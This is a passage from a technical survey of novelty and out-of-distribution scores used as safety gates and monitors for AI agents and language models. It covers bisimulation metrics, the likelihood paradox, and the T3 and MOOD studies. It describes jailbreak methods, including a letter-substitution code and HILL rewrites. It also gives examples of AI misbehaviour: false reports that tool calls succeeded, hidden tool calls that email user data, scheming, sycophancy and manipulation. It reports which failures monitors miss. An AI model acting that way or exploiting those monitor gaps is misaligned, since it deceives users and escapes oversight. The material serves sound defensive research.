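Safe responses point in different directions, so their average is shorter than 1. Suppose its length is 0.6, so that safe responses score 0.6 on average. Suppose also that the unsafe average points the same way and has length $b$, so that unsafe responses score $b$ on average. Safe responses score higher by 0.4 if $b = 0.2$, but unsafe responses score higher by 0.3 if $b = 0.9$. Both cases are possible. For example, $b$ is 0.9 if 95% of unsafe responses point exactly along the safe average and 5% point exactly the opposite way. The safe data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which one holds.

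The real data were close to this construction. The cosine between the safe and unsafe averages ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, presumably because both kinds of response discuss the same topics. The unsafe average was often the longer vector. Scoring by the direction $\mu_s - \mu_u$ removes the ambiguity, because the gap between the mean scores is then $\lVert \mu_s - \mu_u \rVert^2$, which is never negative. This doesn't guarantee a good AUROC.

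Kadadekar limits the conclusion to cosine similarity with a single average. Other methods that learn from one class need their own tests, including those that estimate the density or the boundary of the safe data, such as monitors based on Mahalanobis distance. A nearest-neighbour gate, which compares a situation with individual cases, also needs its own test. But safe cases alone don't establish whether the dangerous ones lie far from them or between them.

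### A distance based on consequences

Two points on opposite sides of a maze wall can be close in a straight line but many steps apart on foot. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, use this example to argue that a useful distance has to reflect how an agent can move through its environment. They also show that the value of a state often jumps between neighbouring points, and propose a measure of smoothness that leaves out jumps over short distances. That may suit an agent trying to collect reward, but a safety gate needs to include those jumps because some of them correspond to the accidents it should prevent.

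Reinforcement learning has a distance that compares states by their consequences. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, introduced the **bisimulation metric**. Up to the choice of weights, it is the solution of

$$d(s, s') = \max_{a} \Big( \lvert r(s,a) - r(s',a) \rvert + \gamma\, W_d\big(P_{s,a},\, P_{s',a}\big) \Big) .$$

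Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P_{s,a}$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between partners over all ways of pairing the possible next states of $s$ with those of $s'$. Since $d$ appears on both sides, the usual method starts with every distance at zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

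*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the main guarantee in its simplest form:

$$\lvert V^*(s) - V^*(s') \rvert \le d(s, s') ,$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can expect from $s$. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, prove the same bound for the value of each individual action. By the same reasoning as in the $2Ld$ bound of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, an agent that reuses the best action from $s'$ in state $s$ loses at most $2d(s,s')$, so the metric provides something very close to local generalization.

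The metric would place the shell commands correctly. In a simple model, each command awaiting approval is a state with two actions, run and cancel. The reward is −1 for losing the home directory and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends after the choice. Running `rm -rf ~/build` and running `rm -rf ~/ build` give rewards that differ by 1, so the two states are 1 apart. The version of the first command with `$HOME` is at distance 0 from it. If the loss appeared only three steps later, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the states 1 apart would still be $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ apart.

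Discounting weakens the signal from distant harms. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) removes the discount by defining the distance through a game. The first player picks one of the two states and an action in it, trying to expose a difference in reward. The second player picks the best matching action in the other state and decides how to pair the next states. The distance is the total difference in reward that the first player can force, and in some environments it is infinite. The game builds on the *lax* bisimulation metric, which allows different actions to match. That would help when an agent needs different tool calls to make the same deletion in two environments.

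These metrics are hard to use at scale. Le Lan and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for the original one grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states. They also call it conservative, because it separates two states if any sequence of actions can distinguish them. For an agent with a shell, two workspaces that differ in one valuable file would be far apart even if the agent would never touch that file, because some command could destroy it. An agent that used this distance to decide when to ask a human would therefore ask too often.

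*On-policy* versions need less computation and are less strict, since they average over the actions that the agent's current policy would take. One of them, MICo, also draws the two next states independently instead of searching for the best pairing. Le Lan and colleagues note that little work exists on metrics for environments the agent can only partly observe. Agents that read tool outputs normally work in such environments.

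### The circularity

All of these distances are built from differences in reward. In an example from Ferns and colleagues with four states and one action, every distance is zero when no state gives a reward. If one state gives a reward, the others differ only in how likely they are to lead to it.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, turn this into a bound for on-policy metrics. With the usual weights, no two states can be farther apart than

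$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{i,j} \lvert r_i^{\pi} - r_j^{\pi} \rvert ,$$

where $r_i^{\pi}$ is the average reward in state $i$ under the current policy $\pi$. Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 agent runs in which nothing went wrong, and defines the reward as 0 for no harm and −1 for harm. Every reward in the logs is 0. A metric learned from them can be zero everywhere, and a gate that used it would treat every situation as familiar and never stop the agent.

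To learn that the stray space matters, the designer needs data in which a home directory is lost, or the same information from another source. But the gate was meant to prevent that loss. The original bisimulation metric considers every action, including untried ones, so in theory it need not collapse, but someone would still have to supply the rewards for the untried actions. A distance based on consequences gives up an advantage of García and Fernández's straight-line distance, which needed no examples of failure.

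Rewarding task success doesn't solve this. Both shell commands remove the build folder, so if the episode ends with a check that the folder is gone, they earn the same reward and the distance between them is zero.

This collapse is a known problem when rewards are sparse. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that when the reward is always zero, training can converge to the same representation for every state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the same failure can occur when rewards are nearly constant.

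The remedies help agents learn, but they don't supply the missing information about harm. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add a bonus reward for transitions that the agent's model predicts badly. They tested their changes on a pole-balancing task that rewarded only 1% of the normal range of angles. The existing method did poorly, while their version solved the task even with irrelevant noise added to the observations. In a gate, however, this bonus would be another novelty score, so the distance would again depend on the assumption that unfamiliar means dangerous. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses predicted rewards in place of observed ones, and proves that distances can't all collapse as long as the predictions contain some random error, though that error doesn't identify which states are dangerous.

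### Partial ways out

A simulator can supply examples of harm without causing any real damage. This is practical for shell commands, because running one in a disposable copy of the home directory would immediately show the effect of the stray space. But an agent with such a copy could test each command there and inspect the result, without measuring any distance. Emails and payments are much harder to simulate because their consequences depend on other people.

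Errors in the simulator also add up. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the error in value from treating nearby states as one when the agent has only a learned model of its environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values range from 0 to 100. An error of 0.001 in the estimated rewards can then add as much as 20 to the bound in the worst case, so the bound guarantees little.

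Designers can also set penalties in advance, for example for deleting files outside a project folder or sending money to a new recipient. The distance then reflects the listed harms. A harm that nobody thought of creates no difference in reward, yet catching such harms was one of the main reasons to use a novelty gate.

Labelled examples of harm are another source. Kadadekar found that between 80 and 634 unsafe responses to other prompts, depending on the collection, recovered most of the performance of the safe-minus-unsafe direction. Unlabelled data can replace labelled examples only if enough of it is unsafe. When 5% of the unlabelled responses were unsafe, the AUROC stayed within 0.063 of chance, and an agent's logs would probably contain a much smaller share of harmful actions. A direction computed from one collection's labels beat chance on the others in all 24 transfer tests, but with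 AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.70.

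## Why likelihood and other out-of-distribution scores can mislead

A probability model seems to remove the need to choose a distance measure. Engineers train it on familiar data, it estimates how likely each new input is, and the gate stops the agent when that likelihood is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of check for neural networks in 1994. A network has little chance to learn how to handle inputs that were rare in its training. The method needs no data labeled for harm, and any language model can supply the probabilities for text.

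Some very unfamiliar inputs get a high likelihood. For continuous data such as pixels or embeddings, the model returns a *density*, which is probability per unit of volume. A density must be multiplied by a volume to give a probability, and ignoring that volume causes much of this problem.

### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that calculates exact densities for images, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of house numbers from another data set, SVHN. The photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned an average house number roughly $2^{3300}$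 times the likelihood of an average photograph of the kind it was trained on.

A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other kinds of image model showed the same error. The effect isn't symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested a detector that treated low likelihood as the sign of an unfamiliar image. Its AUROC for photographs against house numbers was 0.095, which means it ranked the images almost completely backwards. The problem persists in newer image generators. Li and colleagues found that a Diffusion Transformer did reasonably well at recognising photographs of plants and animals as unfamiliar but failed badly on pictures of textures.

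A model can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to familiar data even if it has learned the familiar distribution perfectly. Suppose the familiar data are standard normal in 1,024 coordinates, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The unfamiliar data's squared coordinates average 0.25 instead of 1, so their log density under the model is higher by about 1,024 × 0.75 / 2 = 384 on average. Practically every unfamiliar point then has a higher density than every familiar one. Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar result for a simplified Glow, in which the gap depends on the location and variance of the two data sets and on the curvature of the model's density.

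### Typicality

In the same 1,024 dimensions, the density at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the centre, about $10^{222}$ times as high as at a distance of 32. Yet in practice no sample falls near the centre, because distance concentration also applies to distances from the centre. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1, so its distance is about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. More than 99% of samples lie between 30 and 34 from the centre.

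A thin shell at radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{1023}$. The chance that a sample lands there is therefore proportional to

$$r^{1023}\, e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $r = \sqrt{1023} \approx 31.98$. Near the centre the density is enormous, but there is almost no volume for samples to fall into.

Information theorists call the region where samples do fall the *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on it that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test raises an alarm if

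$$\left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right| > \epsilon .$$

Here $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data, and $\epsilon$ is set so that about 99% of batches drawn from held-out familiar data pass.

With the CIFAR-10 model, the test detected 42% of house-number batches containing two images and all of those containing ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. But an agent usually has to decide about one action at a time. If its gate waits for ten inputs, the agent may already have acted on nine of them.

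The test also assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a different average log likelihood from familiar ones. But one model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing. Even with batches of 25 pictures, the test flagged 1% of the letter batches, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake.

Li and colleagues add that whether a point is typical depends on which property is checked. The point whose 1,024 coordinates all equal 1 is exactly 32 from the centre, so it passes the typicality test. But its average coordinate is 1, which is 32 standard deviations too high, because the average of a sample's coordinates has a standard deviation of only 1/32. The point at the centre has an ordinary average but fails the typicality test because its distance is 0.

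### Density depends on the encoding

Even a perfect density model doesn't settle which cases are unusual, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show. If a designer replaces a number $x$ by $f(x)$, where $f$ is reversible and smooth, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert f'(x) \rvert} .$$

Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density.

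Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so that $x = 0.01$ and $x = 0.81$ both have a density of 1. If someone records $x^2$ instead, the density is $1/(2x)$, which is 50 for the first case and about 0.62 for the second. The densities now differ by a factor of 81, although the cases are the same and $x$ can be recovered by taking a square root.

A gate that stops the 5% of cases with the lowest density would now stop those with $x$ above 0.95. If the records held $\sqrt{x}$ instead, it would stop those with $x$ below 0.05.

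Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, whether a case counts as anomalous shouldn't depend on the choice of reversible encoding. But density depends heavily on that choice. They prove that for any continuous score with a positive minimum, some reversible encoding makes the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution. Training an encoder to produce normally distributed embeddings therefore doesn't prevent the problem. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they use the same densities.

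The proofs cover continuous data, so they apply to densities over embeddings. A language model gives each sequence of tokens a probability rather than a density, and renaming the tokens doesn't change it. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that tokenization is an arbitrary choice. A passage with a total probability of $10^{-10}$ has a perplexity of 10 if the tokenizer cuts it into ten tokens and about 3.2 if it cuts it into twenty.

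The designer also has to decide which inputs count as the same. Li and colleagues imagine familiar data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of individual breeds rates any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat. That difference doesn't help detect animals that are neither. Similarly, if people phrase a routine request in a thousand ways, a model of exact wordings rates each one as unlikely, even though the request is familiar.

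### Likelihood ratios

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on the encoding. In the squaring example, both densities contain the factor $1/(2x)$, and it cancels.

Ren and colleagues used such a ratio because they had found that likelihood mostly reflected uninteresting background. In the clothing and digit images, it rose with the share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. They trained a second model on copies of the familiar data in which they had replaced characters or pixel values at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. This should destroy the specific patterns but leave the general statistics. Their score is

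$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)},$$

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for distinguishing clothing from digits, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for distinguishing photographs from house numbers. It rose only from 0.626 to 0.755 for DNA from newly discovered classes of bacteria. The DNA test is the closest of the three to text, because its data are sequences of letters and the unfamiliar classes are related to the familiar ones.

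The method assumes that an input splits into independent background and specific parts, and that both models capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using other unfamiliar data, though they found that simulated examples can work instead. Le Lan and Dinh describe the second density as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

Any out-of-distribution score depends on a guess about where unfamiliar data will lie, because the familiar data can't show this. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A correct density model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the familiar mean far below zero gives 0.92, the best possible, because it scores larger numbers as more unusual. If the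 unfamiliar data had mean −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08.

### Changes of meaning and changes of style

Text can be unfamiliar because it asks for something new or because it is written in a new way. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) call the first a *semantic shift* and the second a *background shift*, which includes changes of subject area. For a program that judges whether reviews are favourable, words of praise are semantic features, while the subject, such as a film or a book, is a background feature because it doesn't affect the verdict.

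The study compared two scores, perplexity under GPT-2 and a RoBERTa classifier's confidence in its top label, after fine-tuning both models on the familiar data. These models are tiny by current standards, so the figures below are mostly of historical interest, but the pattern follows from what each score measures.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Main change | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence |
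|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries in four classes | Entries in ten other classes | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | Business reviews | Domain | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews edited to reverse the verdict | Meaning | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs with "and true is true" added five times | Style | 0.196 | 0.516 |
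| Sentence pairs | Pairs built on antonyms | Meaning | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity depends on everything in a text, including its subject and style, and it detected ordinary changes of domain better than the classifier's confidence did in 11 of 12 tests. Confidence depends mainly on the features that help the classifier choose a label, and it was better at detecting new classes.

Neither score shows whether the classifier will still be accurate on unfamiliar text. Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet a classifier trained on film reviews was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4%) than on the film reviews (93.8%). In another test, a classifier trained on image captions to judge whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% accuracy to 67.5% on a different collection. Perplexity separated those two collections about as well,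 with an AUROC of 0.946. A gate based on perplexity would have stopped the agent in both cases, but stopping would have been much use only in the second.

The scores in the last two rows of the table are far below chance because repetition makes text easy to predict. In the antonym pairs, one sentence repeats most of the other. Arora and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this by adding repetitive text. An agent's context is often repetitive even without an attacker, because it contains logs, tables and several copies of the same file.

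When an agent pays invoices, a supplier's new layout may greatly raise perplexity even though only the style has changed. A fraudulent account number in the old layout changes only a few digits, and the model couldn't have predicted the digits of a genuine new account either, so perplexity may not reveal the fraud.

### The wrong question

Li and colleagues object more broadly to scores taken from classifiers. They argue that a detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different source, but these scores measure other things. Feature-based scores detect only unusual features, as the dogs and cats example showed. Uncertainty-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about which of the labels it was trained on applies.

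A classifier's uncertainty about the label can be high even when the input is familiar. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce low uncertainty. After training on cars and trucks, a small network labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence.

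Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar data sets, label-confidence thresholds set to pass 95% of familiar images also passed 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. With a language model trained to judge sentence pairs, about 95% of pairs from one unfamiliar collection passed, as did 83% to 88% from another.

An agent's "known labels" might be its available tools. Its uncertainty about which tool to call could then be low in a completely new situation if one tool obviously fits the request, and high in a routine situation if two tools would work equally well.

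Even when the network has learned the right features, irrelevant ones can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data, as in the narrow-shift example. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar data to pick the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar data set made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar data to expect.

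They also tested several popular repairs:

- Training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection of most new categories. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories photographed or processed differently.
- An extra "none of the above" class worked only for things resembling its training examples. After training with cups and skyscrapers in that class, a network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to one of its known classes, porcupines.
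- Uncertainty about the network's own parameters became less useful as the amount of familiar data grew. More data settles the parameters, but it doesn't make unfamiliar inputs disappear.

The last result is also relevant to ThriftyDAgger, which scores novelty by how much several networks disagree. That score may work best while training data are scarce.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and broader training help. But even with features from the largest model they tested, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images scored more than five points below a perfect AUROC on the hardest data set. Irrelevant features may be the bigger obstacle for language models. Kadadekar's tests are consistent with this, because using labels revealed a safety signal in embeddings that measuring similarity to safe responses had missed.

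### A reply from benchmark testing

The tests used to evaluate detectors can also be faulty, a separate problem that Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, calls complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, when tested with memos as the unfamiliar class. But memos were in both the training data and the detector's reference set, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

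Correcting the tests did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone matched it. In one text test, where the unfamiliar class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.882. The model's responses contained the information needed to separate the classes, but the detectors had no means of identifying which part of it was relevant.

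Detection results also transfer poorly between models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detection methods on 56 image models and found that the pairing of model and method accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance. Training methods that raised a model's accuracy sometimes made detection worse. A team that upgrades the encoder behind a gate therefore has to retest the score as well as recalibrate the threshold, even if the new encoder is better at other tasks.

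## Tests of novelty scores as safety monitors for language models

Two studies from 2026 tested novelty scores on text labelled as harmful, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor can learn what safe text looks like and treat large departures from it as threats, without seeing any harmful examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that novelty scores add a few percentage points to the recall of a monitor that has learned from harmful examples, and help very little with failures involving tools. Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different choices of unfamiliar text.

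### How T3 scores a prompt

T3, the method in *Trust the Typical*, assumes that ordinary requests occupy a compact region of embedding space and that attacks must fall outside it. Its reference set contains about 40,000 safe prompts from public datasets used to train assistants to follow instructions, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

T3 uses three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2), each of which turns a prompt into an embedding of unit length. It draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach that text's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around every text under test, just large enough to reach the $k$-th nearest of the other texts under test. Each encoder yields four features. T3 takes this approach from *Forte* (2024), a detector for unusual images.

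| Feature | Value for a text under test |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the text lies inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the text, divided by $km$ |
| Recall | Share of the reference texts that lie inside the text's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one reference text lies inside the text's own ball, otherwise 0 |

("Recall" in this table does not mean the share of unsafe cases caught.) The three encoders together give twelve numbers for each text. T3 fits a simple model to these numbers for safe texts and gives a high score to any text whose numbers are unusual under that model. One version uses a mixture of normal distributions, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe data. Neither version estimates a density over the embeddings themselves, so T3 should avoid the worst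 effects of the likelihood paradox.

A text's recall and coverage depend on which other texts are tested with it. Suppose the reference texts sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the test batch contains a safe text at 1.4 and harmful texts at 6 and 6.5. With $k = 1$, the ball around each text extends to its nearest neighbour in the same set. The ball around the text at 6 therefore has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference text, so its coverage is 0. Without the text at 6.5, the nearest other test text is the safe one, 4.6 away. The ball then includes the reference text at 2, and coverage becomes 1, although the text at 6 hasn't changed.

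Most of T3's advantage over a simpler version came from the two features it uses besides precision and density. On four collections of harmful text, precision and density alone gave AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97, while all four features gave at least 0.997. Those tests supplied many harmful texts from one source at once, but an agent with a single pending action provides no such batch. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry report in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* that typicality methods generally do poorly on single inputs.

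The recall feature also depends on batch size. Ganguly and colleagues prove that its expected value for a safe text is $k/n$ in a batch of $n$ texts. With $k = 5$, that is 0.0005 for a batch of 10,000 and 0.16 for a batch of 32, so a model fitted at one size could misclassify ordinary texts at another. Their deployment test used batches of 32, but it measured speed and found that T3 slowed text generation by 1.5% to 6%. A designer could keep the batch size constant by scoring each new prompt with the same set of other texts, but T3's accuracy would then need to be tested again.

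### Toxic posts and plain requests

The next table shows AUROCs for distinguishing harmful texts from held-out safe prompts. The ranges for T3 cover both versions. DuoGuard is a *guard model*, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether text is safe.

| Harmful texts | T3 | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six toxicity and hate-speech sets | 0.92–0.99 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.62–0.73 | 0.79–0.89 |
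| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

On the toxicity sets, T3 clearly beat DuoGuard. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, came closest to T3, scoring 0.92 to 0.98. The other rows are mostly direct requests for something harmful. Among these, T3 did well on AdvBench but much worse on BeaverTails and XSTest, where DuoGuard was clearly better.

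The two ordinary distance scores did worse than guessing on most of the direct requests. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, so a gate that stopped the most typical prompts instead would have scored 0.78. One likely reason is that a harmful request is often a single plain question, whereas collections of safe instructions also include pasted passages, code and odd tasks.

T3 partly corrects this reversal. It scores texts by how unusual their neighbourhood features are, so it can flag a text for being too close to its neighbours as well as too far from them. This may explain the jump from 0.27 to 0.96 on AdvBench.

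Another set of figures in *Trust the Typical* appears to be mislabeled. Ganguly and colleagues define "FPR@95" as the share of safe prompts flagged when the monitor catches 95% of harmful ones. But in a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but would be 10.9 of the 250 safe ones. The figures therefore appear to give the share of harmful texts that T3 lets through when 95% of safe texts pass, the convention Sun and colleagues used for images. If so, T3 missed 2% to 3% of the offensive posts in OffensEval, 16% to 17% of AdvBench, and 81% to 88% of XSTest. The headline claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives would then refer to missed harmful texts, not safe texts wrongly flagged.

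### Genre, language or harm

The safe texts in these tests are instructions to an assistant, while many of the harmful ones are social-media posts or online comments. Such posts and comments would look unusual among instructions even if they were friendly, so a score that detected only genre could do very well.

A gate that flagged 98% of tweets, whatever they contained, and 5% of instructions would separate hateful tweets from instructions almost perfectly, but it would do no better than chance at separating hateful tweets from harmless ones. The missing control is a set of harmless texts from the same source as the harmful ones. Without it, an AUROC of 0.99 on hate speech could mean that the score responds to harm, genre or both.

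The multilingual tests have the same problem. T3 scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on one collection of toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm leaves the same geometric trace in every language. Language can't fully explain these scores, because T3 scored about as high on the English prompts as on the rest. But the English prompts came from a different collection than the safe ones, so a difference in genre could also explain the scores. Ruling out a language effect in the other 13 languages would require showing that T3 passes harmless prompts in languages such as German or Korean.

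In a further test, on the WildGuardMix prompt collection, every prompt marked as adversarial was labelled "harmful", even if its content was harmless. T3 scored 0.86 to 0.89 on the human-labelled part. Under this labelling, a monitor can improve its score by detecting an odd style, whether or not the prompt is dangerous.

Results are mixed when safe and harmful texts have more in common. T3 and every other method tested scored about 0.5 on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about assistant behaviour. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity and other toxic material in the safe data. The two responses in a pair often differ by little more than a phrase, and their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95. These scores agree with Kadadekar's audit, in which similarity to safe responses was barely better than guessing once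 the prompts were matched.

### The case for T3

T3's results on OR-Bench are the best evidence that it detects more than genre. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, which assistants often refuse by mistake, and toxic prompts that they should refuse. T3 separated the two with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, about as well as DuoGuard. Both kinds of prompt come from the same benchmark, so crude differences of genre can't explain the result, though subtler differences in style might. For this test, T3's reference set was 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so it included harmless requests that sound alarming, which a general collection of instructions might not contain.

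T3 also detected an attack meant to look ordinary. The HILL method rewrites a harmful request as a student's question, such as asking for help understanding a chemical reaction. T3 separated 46 HILL prompts from 250 held-out Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the phrasing of the harmful intent is still unusual. Since one method produced all 46 prompts, T3 could also have been detecting their shared template. Testing it on harmless student questions written to the same template would distinguish the two explanations.

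T3 needs no harmful data, and 500 safe examples were enough for a high AUROC on most benchmarks. But when a larger, four-billion-parameter embedding model replaced the encoder, AUROCs on the six toxicity sets fell to between 0.70 and 0.89 for one version of T3 and between 0.88 and 0.95 for the other.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on a well-chosen reference set and fails where safe and harmful content overlap. They recommend using T3 as a fast first screen and a method that reasons about intent for cases near the boundary. Feng and colleagues tested a related combination of novelty scores and a guard model.

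### Keeping a failure unfamiliar

Failures that are new to an existing guard model are hard to find, because developers train these models on vast safety datasets that they may not publish. Even a new failure would soon enter the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure. They called the resulting benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

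Four of the seven test sets contain prompts unlike those in training:

- **Jailbreaks** use tricks to get past a model's safety training. In one example, a simple letter-substitution code hides a question about sabotaging an airliner's navigation.
- **Missing tools** covers false claims about tool calls. An assistant tries to create a playlist, receives an error message and tells the user that the playlist is ready.
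- **Hidden tool calls** are actions the user never requested. Asked whether 17 is a prime number, an assistant first emails the user's profile and chat log to someone else, then answers correctly.
- **Insecure code** does what the user asked but contains a security hole.

In the other three sets, the prompts resemble the training prompts and only the responses are new. *Scheming* responses include reasoning about a concealed harmful goal. *Extreme sycophancy* responses flatter users and endorse their mistakes, for example by praising a question about spark plugs and advising the user to skip a check. *Controlling* responses steer people towards actions that will hurt them. The genre problem affects these three sets less, because a monitor can't detect the failure from an unusual prompt.

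Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search the training data for each excluded failure. The judge usually flagged less than 1% of a sample as matches, though it flagged 7.8% for controlling responses. They attribute most of the matches to the judge's errors. The underlying language models' original training on general text will have included jailbreaks and insecure code, so the failures are new only relative to the safety training.

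### What novelty scores added to a guard model

The guard model is a fine-tuned language model that scores how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. The perplexity score comes from a second model, fine-tuned to predict safe conversations. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the guard model's internal activations lie from those for safe training conversations. To combine them, Feng and colleagues add the scores:

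$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They choose the largest weight $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe ones trigger an alarm. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
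|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
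| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

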